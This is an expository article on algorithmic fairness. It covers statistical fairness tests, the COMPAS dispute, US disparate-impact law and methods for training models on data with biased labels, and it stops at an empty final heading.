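# How algorithmic fairness became an obligation of AI developers

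## Fairness as a statistical property of a model

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer models used in decisions about people discriminate by race, sex or another protected attribute (one on which the law forbids discrimination). Banks use such models to choose borrowers, employers use them to screen applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers began by comparing a model's outputs across groups to see whether some statistic was equal. They soon had many statistics to choose from. In *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) recall a popular 2018 tutorial on 21 definitions of fairness, and the number of definitions has grown since.

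After years of argument over which statistical test a fair model should pass, lawmakers and the public came to expect firms to look for unfair discrimination in AI systems, remove it and answer for it. This applied to both developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them to make decisions. Some legislatures wrote the expectation into law, but in 2026 several governments weakened or postponed those laws.

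### From records to a decision

A predictive model is built from records of past cases, such as a lender's files on old loans. Each file lists features of the borrower, such as income and payment history, and the outcome, which is either default or repayment. A training program searches for a formula that predicts the outcome from the features with as few errors as possible on these files. For a new applicant, the formula returns a score, often an estimated probability of default. The lender then picks a threshold, refuses applicants who score above it and lends to the rest. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of borrowers who default but also turns away more people who would have repaid.

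When the lender later learns who defaulted, it can describe its decisions for any group of applicants with a few rates:

- The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome the model predicts, here default.
- The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. The rest are false negatives, people it misses.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags.
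- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome.

A developer can change whom a model flags and misses by changing the model or its threshold, but the base rate depends on the population and its records.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects "fairness through unawareness", the practice of deleting the protected attribute from the data, because other features often carry the same information. A home address, for example, can stand in for race. Much of the research therefore tests a model's results, regardless of its inputs.

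### The tests

In the formulas below, A is the protected attribute, with groups a and b, and S is the score. Y = 1 means a person has the outcome, and Ŷ = 1 means the model selects that person. Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the model selects a member of group a.

Demographic parity holds when the model selects the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, object to this test because it ignores Y. A lender could pass by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, so long as the percentages match. This could happen unintentionally if the lender had too little data on one group to tell which of its members were creditworthy. If the groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicts every outcome correctly fails the test. In *Fair prediction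 with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) sees a use for demographic parity in hiring and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two tests that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity concerns only the people who truly qualify for the good decision. Let Y = 1 now mean that an applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 that the lender approves the loan. The lender must then approve the same share of would-be repayers in each group:

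Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Under equal opportunity, if a lender approves 80 of the 100 applicants in group a who would repay, it must approve 32 of the 40 in group b who would repay. Equal opportunity puts no condition on applicants who would default. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among those applicants (Y = 0), so the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A perfectly accurate model meets both criteria, whatever the base rates.

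A developer can meet these tests without retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues set a separate threshold on the trained model's score for each group, with some random selection where equalized odds requires it. They argue that this shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the decision maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data.

Calibration concerns the meaning of the score. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group, for every score s:

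Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version of calibration, in which 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 must have the outcome, in each group separately. Without this, they point out, a decision maker has an incentive to interpret the same score differently depending on the person's group. Predictive parity is a similar requirement for yes-or-no decisions. It requires that flagged people have the outcome equally often in each group, which means the groups have equal positive predictive values. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the flagged members of one group may have higher scores on average.

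All of these tests compare groups. Castelnovo and colleagues also describe individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions, and a family of definitions under which a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one with a different protected attribute. Individual fairness is intuitive but hard to apply, because deciding which people count as similar is almost as difficult as defining fairness.

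The group tests use only three columns of data (outcome, group, and prediction or score) and no information about how the features came to be related. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical columns, so that no such test can tell them apart, even though the relationships behind the columns differ in ways that could change an observer's view of what is fair.

### The COMPAS dispute

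The argument over these tests became public through COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts and jails. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the tool was biased against black defendants.

ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept those whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and analyzed the defendants with two years of follow-up. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, and the reporters treated any higher score as a prediction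 of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Scored above 4 | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Not arrested again, but scored above 4 (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but scored low (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
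| Arrested again, among those scored above 4 (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to be labeled higher risk, and white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than black reoffenders to have been labeled low risk. The gap narrowed in a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, but black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score. The reporters found that 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases had been matched to the wrong records, which is too small an error to explain gaps of this size.

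Northpointe replied that its tool satisfied predictive parity, the bottom row of the table, because a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. In a separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp criticized ProPublica's analysis and argued that the proper test was calibration, which COMPAS passed. Chouldechova then analyzed the same Broward data and confirmed the facts on each side. The scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off from 4 upward. But error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs, including the stricter cut-off of 7 that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

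### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings belong together. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate, PPV for its positive predictive value and FPR for its false positive rate. In any group, these four numbers obey

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The equation follows from counting flags. Correct flags make up a share p × TPR of the group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the share of wrong flags by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

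Suppose a model is used on two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, it flags 80% of the true cases, and 80% of the people it flags are true cases.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

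The model is four times as likely to wrongly flag someone without the outcome in group a as in group b, even though it detects the same share of people with the outcome in both groups and its flags are correct equally often.

A developer can equalize the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To bring group a down to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the model can make only 25 wrong flags and 100 correct ones there, so it misses 400 of the 500 true cases. Alternatively, the developer can let group b's rate rise to 20% by flagging more people. The model then makes 160 wrong flags and 160 correct ones, so a flag in group b is right only half the time. The same tradeoff appears in the COMPAS data. Chouldechova calculated that, to match the false positive rate for white defendants with equally reliable flags, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants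 who went on to reoffend, up from 28%.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people without the outcome is the same in both groups, and the average score of people with the outcome is also the same in both groups. The two conditions on averages are analogous to equal error rates. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

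The two groups above show why. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. For example, ten people with a score of 0.3 add 3 to the sum, and three of them have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Group a gives 500x + 500y = 500, or x = 1 − y. Group b gives 800x + 200y = 200, or 4x = 1 − y. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

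Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including scoring by a panel of human judges.

The theorems do not settle which test to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Chouldechova comes closer to recommending one by examining how the errors could affect sentencing. Suppose that a court gives the maximum sentence to defendants labelled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups then differ by the gap between maximum and minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the two sentences are twelve months apart, the COMPAS figures imply that black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half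 months more, on average, than white defendants who do not reoffend. Serious criminal records do not fully explain this difference, since the gap in false positive rates persisted among defendants with few prior offences and among those facing only misdemeanour charges. She concludes that, at least in some cases, it may be better to give up predictive parity, for instance by using different cut-offs for each group. All of these calculations count an arrest as an offence, so they mislead if the police catch offenders from one group more often.

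### Discrimination in law

American law had concepts of discrimination long before computers were used to score defendants. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes two theories under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and the claimant has to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the second theory to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company had required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for jobs where neither had been shown to relate to performance, and the requirements excluded far more black workers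 than white ones. Congress put the doctrine into statute in 1991.

Computer scientists often use the term disparate treatment without requiring intent. Castelnovo and colleagues define it as treating two people differently when they differ only in the protected attribute. By that definition, the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed are disparate treatment, because two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. An employer who uses such thresholds to close a gap between groups may answer a disparate impact claim but invite a disparate treatment claim.

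To spot a disparity, federal enforcement agencies have long used a rule of thumb from their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally take it as evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest one. With b as the group that has the highest rate, the warning sign is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) < 0.8

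The four-fifths rule is a looser form of demographic parity that sets a minimum ratio between selection rates instead of requiring them to be equal. Like demographic parity, it ignores actual outcomes. Suppose an employer uses the model from the worked example to reject everyone it flags. The employer keeps 50% of group a and 80% of group b, a ratio of 62.5%, which fails the rule. A perfect model would reject as many people from each group as this one does, so it would fail by the same margin. The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates. An employer who rejects 20% of one group and 10% of another rejects the first group at twice the rate but passes, because 80% is almost nine tenths of 90%. A ratio below four fifths is therefore a reason to investigate. In court, liability depends on whether the employer can justify the practice and whether a less harmful alternative was available.

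The rule's legal status is in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unlawful. The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. The EEOC also plans to rescind much of the 1978 guidelines. The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

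### What accountability adds

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A statistical test does not create such a relationship. ProPublica could examine COMPAS partly because Florida has strong open-records laws and the county sheriff held the scores. Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing a test that it passed. Neither the reporters nor the academics who joined the argument had the authority to decide between the tests, or to impose any consequence on the company beyond bad publicity.

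Whether a model passes a fairness test depends on a table of outcomes, groups and predictions. Anyone with the table can check whether the model passes, but the model may fail the same test on a different population. A developer's duty to look for discrimination, act on it and justify the result concerns the firm's conduct, and the firm owes it to a body that can judge it. A firm that runs every test and publishes only the one its model happens to pass has made a true statement about its model but neglected this duty. A firm whose model fails a test can still meet the duty if it found the disparity, tried to reduce it and can justify what remains. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) doubts that a model's statistics are the right thing to argue about. Even if they are, the theorems imply that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, somebody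 has to choose which test the model will fail, and this duty makes the developer explain that choice.

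## Training on data with biased labels

Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all rely on recorded outcomes. So does ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, which picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data, counting any disagreement with the records as an error. If the records are wrong about one group, the model reproduces the mistake, and a fairness test that uses the same records can miss it.

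### How bias enters the records

Label bias means that the recorded outcomes for one group are wrong more often than for others, or wrong in one direction. It often comes from the people who make the records. For example, a company that trains a résumé screener on a biased hiring manager's past scores is using that manager's judgments as the correct answers.

Selection bias occurs when training data leave out some people in a way that depends on their group or outcome. A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. If it used to turn away creditworthy applicants from one group, its files contain too few good borrowers from that group, even if every file is accurate.

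Developers can also bias the labels by choosing a poor stand-in for the outcome they care about. No record shows who would have made a good employee, so a developer may train a model to predict supervisors' ratings instead. Even if every rating is recorded correctly, the ratings may be a poor guide to who does the job well.

Any of these faults can make an unfair model look fair. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. The records are right about A but list 60 of B's qualified applicants as unqualified, and all 60 live in a district with no other qualified applicants. A model that uses addresses can learn to reject the whole district and match the records perfectly. According to those records, it has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity.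 In reality it accepts all of A's qualified applicants and only 40% of B's. The model does fail demographic parity, which compares acceptance rates without using the records of who was qualified, because it accepts 50% of A and 20% of B.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Health systems in the United States run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. Outside researchers can rarely study such a tool in detail, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicts, along with health records for 6,079 Black and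 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The hospital automatically selected patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

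The disparity came from the developer's choice to predict patients' medical costs in the coming year. The algorithm predicted these costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the obstacles poor patients face in getting care even with insurance, patients' distrust, and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients. An auditor who checked the algorithm's calibration against recorded costs would have passed it.

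To measure the effect, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

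| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of the three outcomes as a measure of who needs help, but the Black share of the high-risk group nearly doubles from the first outcome to the last.

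Review by doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, with 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They kept the rest of the training process and added no fairness constraint. They could replace the label because better measures of health existed, but many developers have only the biased label.

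### When a fairness constraint recovers the right model

Developers usually add a fairness constraint to training to promote equal treatment, and they expect to lose some accuracy. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether a constraint could instead make a model more accurate when the training data are biased.

In their setup, the data on an advantaged group A are correct and the data on a disadvantaged group B are not. B makes up a share r of the population. Each group has a best classifier, meaning the rule that predicts true outcomes from the available features with the fewest errors. Blum and Stangl assume that the two rules accept the same share of their groups, and that the true outcome differs from the rule's prediction at random with the same probability η, below one half, in both. The groups therefore have equal base rates. Bias then damages the data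 on B in two ways:

- **Under-representation bias:** a positive example (a qualified person, say) stays in the data with probability β₊, and a negative one with probability β₋.
- **Labeling bias:** each positive example that stays in the data turns into a recorded negative with probability ν.

Ordinary training can fail badly on such data. Suppose the best rule accepts 90 people in group B, of whom 60 are qualified and 30 are not. If only a third of the qualified people stay in the data, it contains 20 qualified and 30 unqualified people with promising features. Because most of these 50 people are unqualified, training produces a rule that rejects them all.

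Blum and Stangl studied training that picks the model with the fewest recorded errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded data. They proved that it recovers the best classifier for the true data, given unlimited training examples, if two conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If the first condition fails, a model that rejects everyone has fewer recorded errors than the best classifier, and if the second fails, a model that accepts everyone has fewer.

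In the example of the two groups, A and B again have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants each, and the records list 60 of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. This time the 60 are a random sample of B's qualified applicants, so their features don't distinguish them from the rest. But the features perfectly separate qualified from unqualified applicants, so η = 0.

| Model | Recorded errors in A | Recorded errors in B | Total | Recorded true positive rates (A, B) |
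|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all the qualified (the true rule) | 0 | 60 | 60 | 100%, 100% |
| Accept A's qualified, reject all of B | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100%, 0% |
| Reject everyone | 100 | 40 | 140 | 0%, 0% |

Ordinary training chooses the model that rejects all of B, which makes 40 errors. The equal opportunity constraint rules out that model because its true positive rates differ between the groups. Rejecting everyone satisfies the constraint but makes 140 errors, and rejecting the same fraction of qualified people in both groups makes between 60 and 140. The true rule makes the fewest errors of the permitted models, so training chooses it.

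The true rule satisfies the constraint even on the damaged records because the mistakes are random. The 40 applicants still listed as qualified are a fair sample of all 100, so a rule that accepts every qualified applicant accepts all 40. Group A's records supply the correct information. A model that satisfies the constraint cannot reject qualified applicants from B without also rejecting qualified applicants from A, and each of those rejections in A counts as an error.

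The constraint works only if A is large enough. If A shrinks to 10 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants, the true rule still makes 60 recorded errors, while rejecting everyone makes 10 + 40 = 50, so training produces a model that rejects everyone. With these numbers, the first condition reduces to 1 − 1.2r > 0. The left side is 0.4 when the groups are equal in size, 0 when A has 40 members and B has 200, where the two models tie, and −0.09 when A has 20 members and B has 200. The method therefore works best when the disadvantaged group is small. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the constraint recovers the best classifier however severe the bias, as long as some correctly labeled positives from B remain in the data.

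The mistakes in the labels must also be random. If the 60 applicants all live in one district, as in the earlier example, the model that rejects everyone from that district makes no recorded errors and satisfies equal opportunity, so the constraint does not rule that model out.

Equalized odds is less useful here. Under the same conditions as equal opportunity, it recovers the best classifier when the only problem is that positive examples are missing from the data, but it fails under labeling bias. In the example, the true rule accepts 60 of the 160 B applicants recorded as unqualified. Its recorded false positive rate is therefore 37.5% in B and zero in A, so equalized odds rules it out.

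### Reweighting the records

A developer can also give some records more weight than others without changing the training objective. Blum and Stangl analyzed a simple version that weights B's recorded positives until the ratio of positives to negatives matches A's. In the example, the ratio is 100 to 100 in A and 40 to 160 in B, so each of B's 40 positives counts four times. Rejecting B's qualified applicants now adds 160 to the weighted training error, while accepting them adds 60. The correction works even if A has only 10 qualified and 10 unqualified members, as long as their ratio is accurate.

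Reweighting fails when two biases offset each other in a group's recorded share of qualified people. Suppose that a quarter of each group is qualified and that B has 400 members. The data leave out 200 of B's 300 unqualified people and list half of its 100 qualified people as unqualified. B's records now show 50 qualified people out of 200, which is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. Half of B's qualified people are still mislabeled, though, and a little more mislabeling would lead training to reject all 100 of them. Equal opportunity training still finds the true rule in this case.

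Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a more general method. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, and that whoever made the records tried to be accurate but had a bias. Formally, the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of unfairness allows. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) For a person with features x and a label y, this assumption implies that

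recorded probability of y ∝ true probability of y × exp(−λ·c(x, y))

Here c(x, y) measures how much the label y contributes to unfairness, and λ is the strength of the bias. Weighting each record by the inverse of the exponential factor cancels the bias. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though for a population with a somewhat different mix of features.

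Nobody knows λ in advance, so their algorithm searches for it. For demographic parity it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on the unweighted records.
2. Compare the share of each group that the model accepts with the share it accepts overall.
3. Raise λ for groups below the overall share and lower it for groups above.
4. Give each recorded positive in a group the weight e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and each recorded negative the weight 1/(1 + e^λ).
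5. Retrain, and repeat from step 2.

In the example, the first model rejects all of B, so λ rises for B. Once a recorded positive counts more than 1.5 times as much as a recorded negative, rejecting B's 40 recorded positives adds more to the weighted error than accepting the 60 people mislabeled as negative. The model then switches to the true rule, which accepts half of each group, and λ stops changing.

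Jiang and Nachum tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digits. They picked 20% of the training images at random, changed their labels to "2", and set the algorithm's target at predicting "2" for 10% of images, the correct share. A model trained on the damaged labels without correction classified 88.18% of test images correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.16%, close to the 97.85% for a model trained on the true labels. Adjusting the finished model's outputs instead gave 89.79%, and adding penalties for unfairness during training gave 94.05%. The test favored the method because the researchers knew the correct share of 2s.

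Jiang and Nachum's reweighting method may also have a legal advantage because it leaves every record unchanged. They point out that some other methods alter labels or features, which the law may prohibit because a court could see it as training on falsified data.

### Wider conditions and the problem with demographic parity

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for equal opportunity training to recover the best rule in that setup. They also relaxed the assumptions to let the probability that an outcome departs from the best rule differ from person to person, up to a cap below one half, if the groups' base rates remain equal. The result also extends to any distribution of data if the model may decline to decide uncertain cases and is penalized each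 time. Under the same two conditions, the constraint then recovers the best such model on the cases that model decides, provided that model satisfies equal opportunity on them.

Bias can also repeat, as when a lender's decisions this year become next year's training data. Sharma and Deshpande modeled this and found limits on how many rounds the method works for. For example, suppose group A has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified members, group B has 200 of each, and each round mislabels a fifth of the B members still recorded as qualified. After six rounds, about 52 of B's 200 qualified members are still recorded as qualified. The true rule makes 148 recorded errors and rejecting everyone makes 152, so the constraint works. After the seventh round, the true rule makes 158 and rejecting everyone makes 142, so training produces a rule that rejects everyone.

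Blum and Stangl considered demographic parity inadequate for all of this. If half of B's qualified members are missing from the data, the true rule accepts half of A but only a third of B's remaining members, so demographic parity excludes that rule. Sharma and Deshpande derived separate conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. The main example meets them because the true rule accepts half of each group.

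That success depends on equal base rates. Suppose the records are entirely correct, and 100 of A's 200 members are qualified but only 50 of B's 200. The true rule accepts 100 people from A and 50 from B, which equal opportunity permits. Demographic parity requires equal numbers from the two groups, so the best model it permits makes 50 errors, for example by accepting 50 unqualified people from B or rejecting 50 qualified people from A.

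Equal opportunity loses this advantage when prediction is imperfect. If the best rule is wrong 20% of the time and accepts half of one group but a quarter of another, it accepts 80% of the truly positive members of the first group and only 57% of those in the second. The best classifiers for two groups with different base rates would then violate equal opportunity, so Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates. They concede that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that groups with very different arrest rates for some crimes commit those crimes at similar rates.

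### Finding the bad labels

Fairness constraints and reweighting try to compensate for bad labels without identifying them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to find the bad labels or measure the harm they do. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed a portion of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and found that this harmed fairness considerably more than having few members of the group in the data. Even when only 20% of these labels were changed, leaving the group out of the training data produced a fairer model than including it. Collecting more data on a neglected group can therefore make a model less fair if the same biased process labels it.

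In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns a weight for each training example along with the model itself, and gives more weight to examples that agree with a small reference dataset. It does this separately for each group, then pulls the groups' results toward a common center so that the largest group does not dominate. They report better fairness and accuracy than earlier methods on benchmark data. But the method assumes the developer already has reference data in which labels do not depend on the protected attribute.

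*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) requires the developer to write a small probabilistic program that describes how the bias arose and becomes part of training. One experiment used photographs of faces with unreliable labels for features such as a slightly open mouth. Training on cleaned labels gave an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) 10.18% higher than training on the original ones. Using only the original labels, the method moved the disparities between groups toward their level in the clean data. Correcting for a single attribute was not enough to make the model fair, because other features correlated with the protected attribute.

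Researchers have also tried to find individual labeling mistakes. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) gave each training example a score that estimated how much it contributed to a model's errors on test cases. They took about 11,800 images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9 and relabeled 20% of the 9s as 4s. Their method flagged almost 90% of the altered labels and 0.40% of the correct ones, or roughly 1,070 real mistakes and 40 false alarms. On chest X-rays, they changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative, and the altered examples again tended to have higher scores. The bias was artificial in both experiments, and the method needs reliable test labels because the scores depend on knowing which test cases the model got wrong.

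Biased labels are harder to find in medical imaging. Many imaging models outline organs or tumors, and their training labels are outlines drawn by people or other programs. If a model draws tumors too large for one group of patients, the error can affect how their surgery or radiotherapy is planned. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual measures of overlap between two outlines combine all errors into a single number, which hides where and how the bias appears.

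Parikh and colleagues' audit does not need correct labels. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and mark the pixels where the model confidently disagrees with the recorded outline. They then compare groups by how common these disagreements are and whether the recorded outlines tend to be too large or too small. They caution that these are only proxy estimates, since the model may have systematic errors of its own. Their method for correcting the bias also needs a group with cleaner labels as a reference. A program can guess which group has cleaner labels by finding the one with the lower training error, but that group's error may be lower because its images are easier.

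Machine-made labels can also create disparities that expert labels do not support. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae on the same 76 images twice, first against experts' outlines and then against another model's. The average overlap rose from 0.897 to 0.973 (1 is a perfect match) because the two models had learned from some of the same labels and made some of the same mistakes. None of the 63 tests for differences between groups was statistically significant against the experts' outlines, but 11 were against the machine's, all comparisons between age groups. The study attributes the change to lower variance in the scores, which makes a difference of a given size easier to detect.

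### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many developers and officials believe that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, finds this claim in a Google paper on AI regulation, in guidance from a banking risk consortium and in a 2023 call for research proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The claim has a sound mathematical basis, because a fairness constraint can only shrink the set of models available in training, so it cannot produce a lower error on the same data.

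The cost varies widely between datasets. Jiang and Nachum measured it on several standard benchmarks:

| Dataset and prediction | Error of ordinary training | Error with equal opportunity | Error with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data: income above $50,000 | 14.15% | 14.46% | 16.51% |
| COMPAS data: reoffending | 31.49% | 33.63% | 35.44% |
| US communities: high crime rate | 11.62% | 26.85% | 30.06% |

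These errors are measured against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, as Jiang and Nachum's method assumes, an increase in error may be partly due to removing the bias.

Cofone argues that the general trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a myth. A model's output stands in for something that nobody can measure directly, such as who will be a good employee, so its accuracy is always measured against an outcome that someone chose. If that outcome is biased, a fairness measure can lower accuracy on it while raising accuracy on what matters. In the health-care study, predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs made the model worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier research that reached the same conclusion through simulation. When models were scored on fair labels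 instead of labels with the same bias as the training data, fairness and accuracy rose together.

But fairness can reduce accuracy, so the trade-off is not a myth in every case. Cofone also argues that there can be no conflict when the definition of fairness is itself about accuracy, as equalized odds is. That does not follow, because a developer may be able to equalize error rates only by increasing the errors in one group. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains that this happens when the most accurate model makes more errors for one group and nothing can improve its predictions for that group. The only way to equalize errors is then to make predictions worse for everyone else. The same study cites cases in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data.

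Whether a trade-off exists can depend on a fact missing from the data. In the main example, 100 B applicants have features that look strong, and the records list 40 of them as qualified. Either all 100 are qualified and 60 of the records are wrong, or the records are right and only 40 are qualified, perhaps because the same features predict less for B than for A. The records are identical in both cases, so ordinary training rejects all of B in both, and equal opportunity training accepts all 100.

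| | Ordinary training | Equal opportunity training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the records | 90% | 85% |
| True accuracy if 60 records are wrong | 75% | 100% |
| True accuracy if the records are right | 90% | 85% |

If the records are wrong, the constraint removes every error. If they are right, it increases the number of errors among 400 people by 20, but 40 qualified applicants from B are no longer turned away.

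### Which bias does the developer have?

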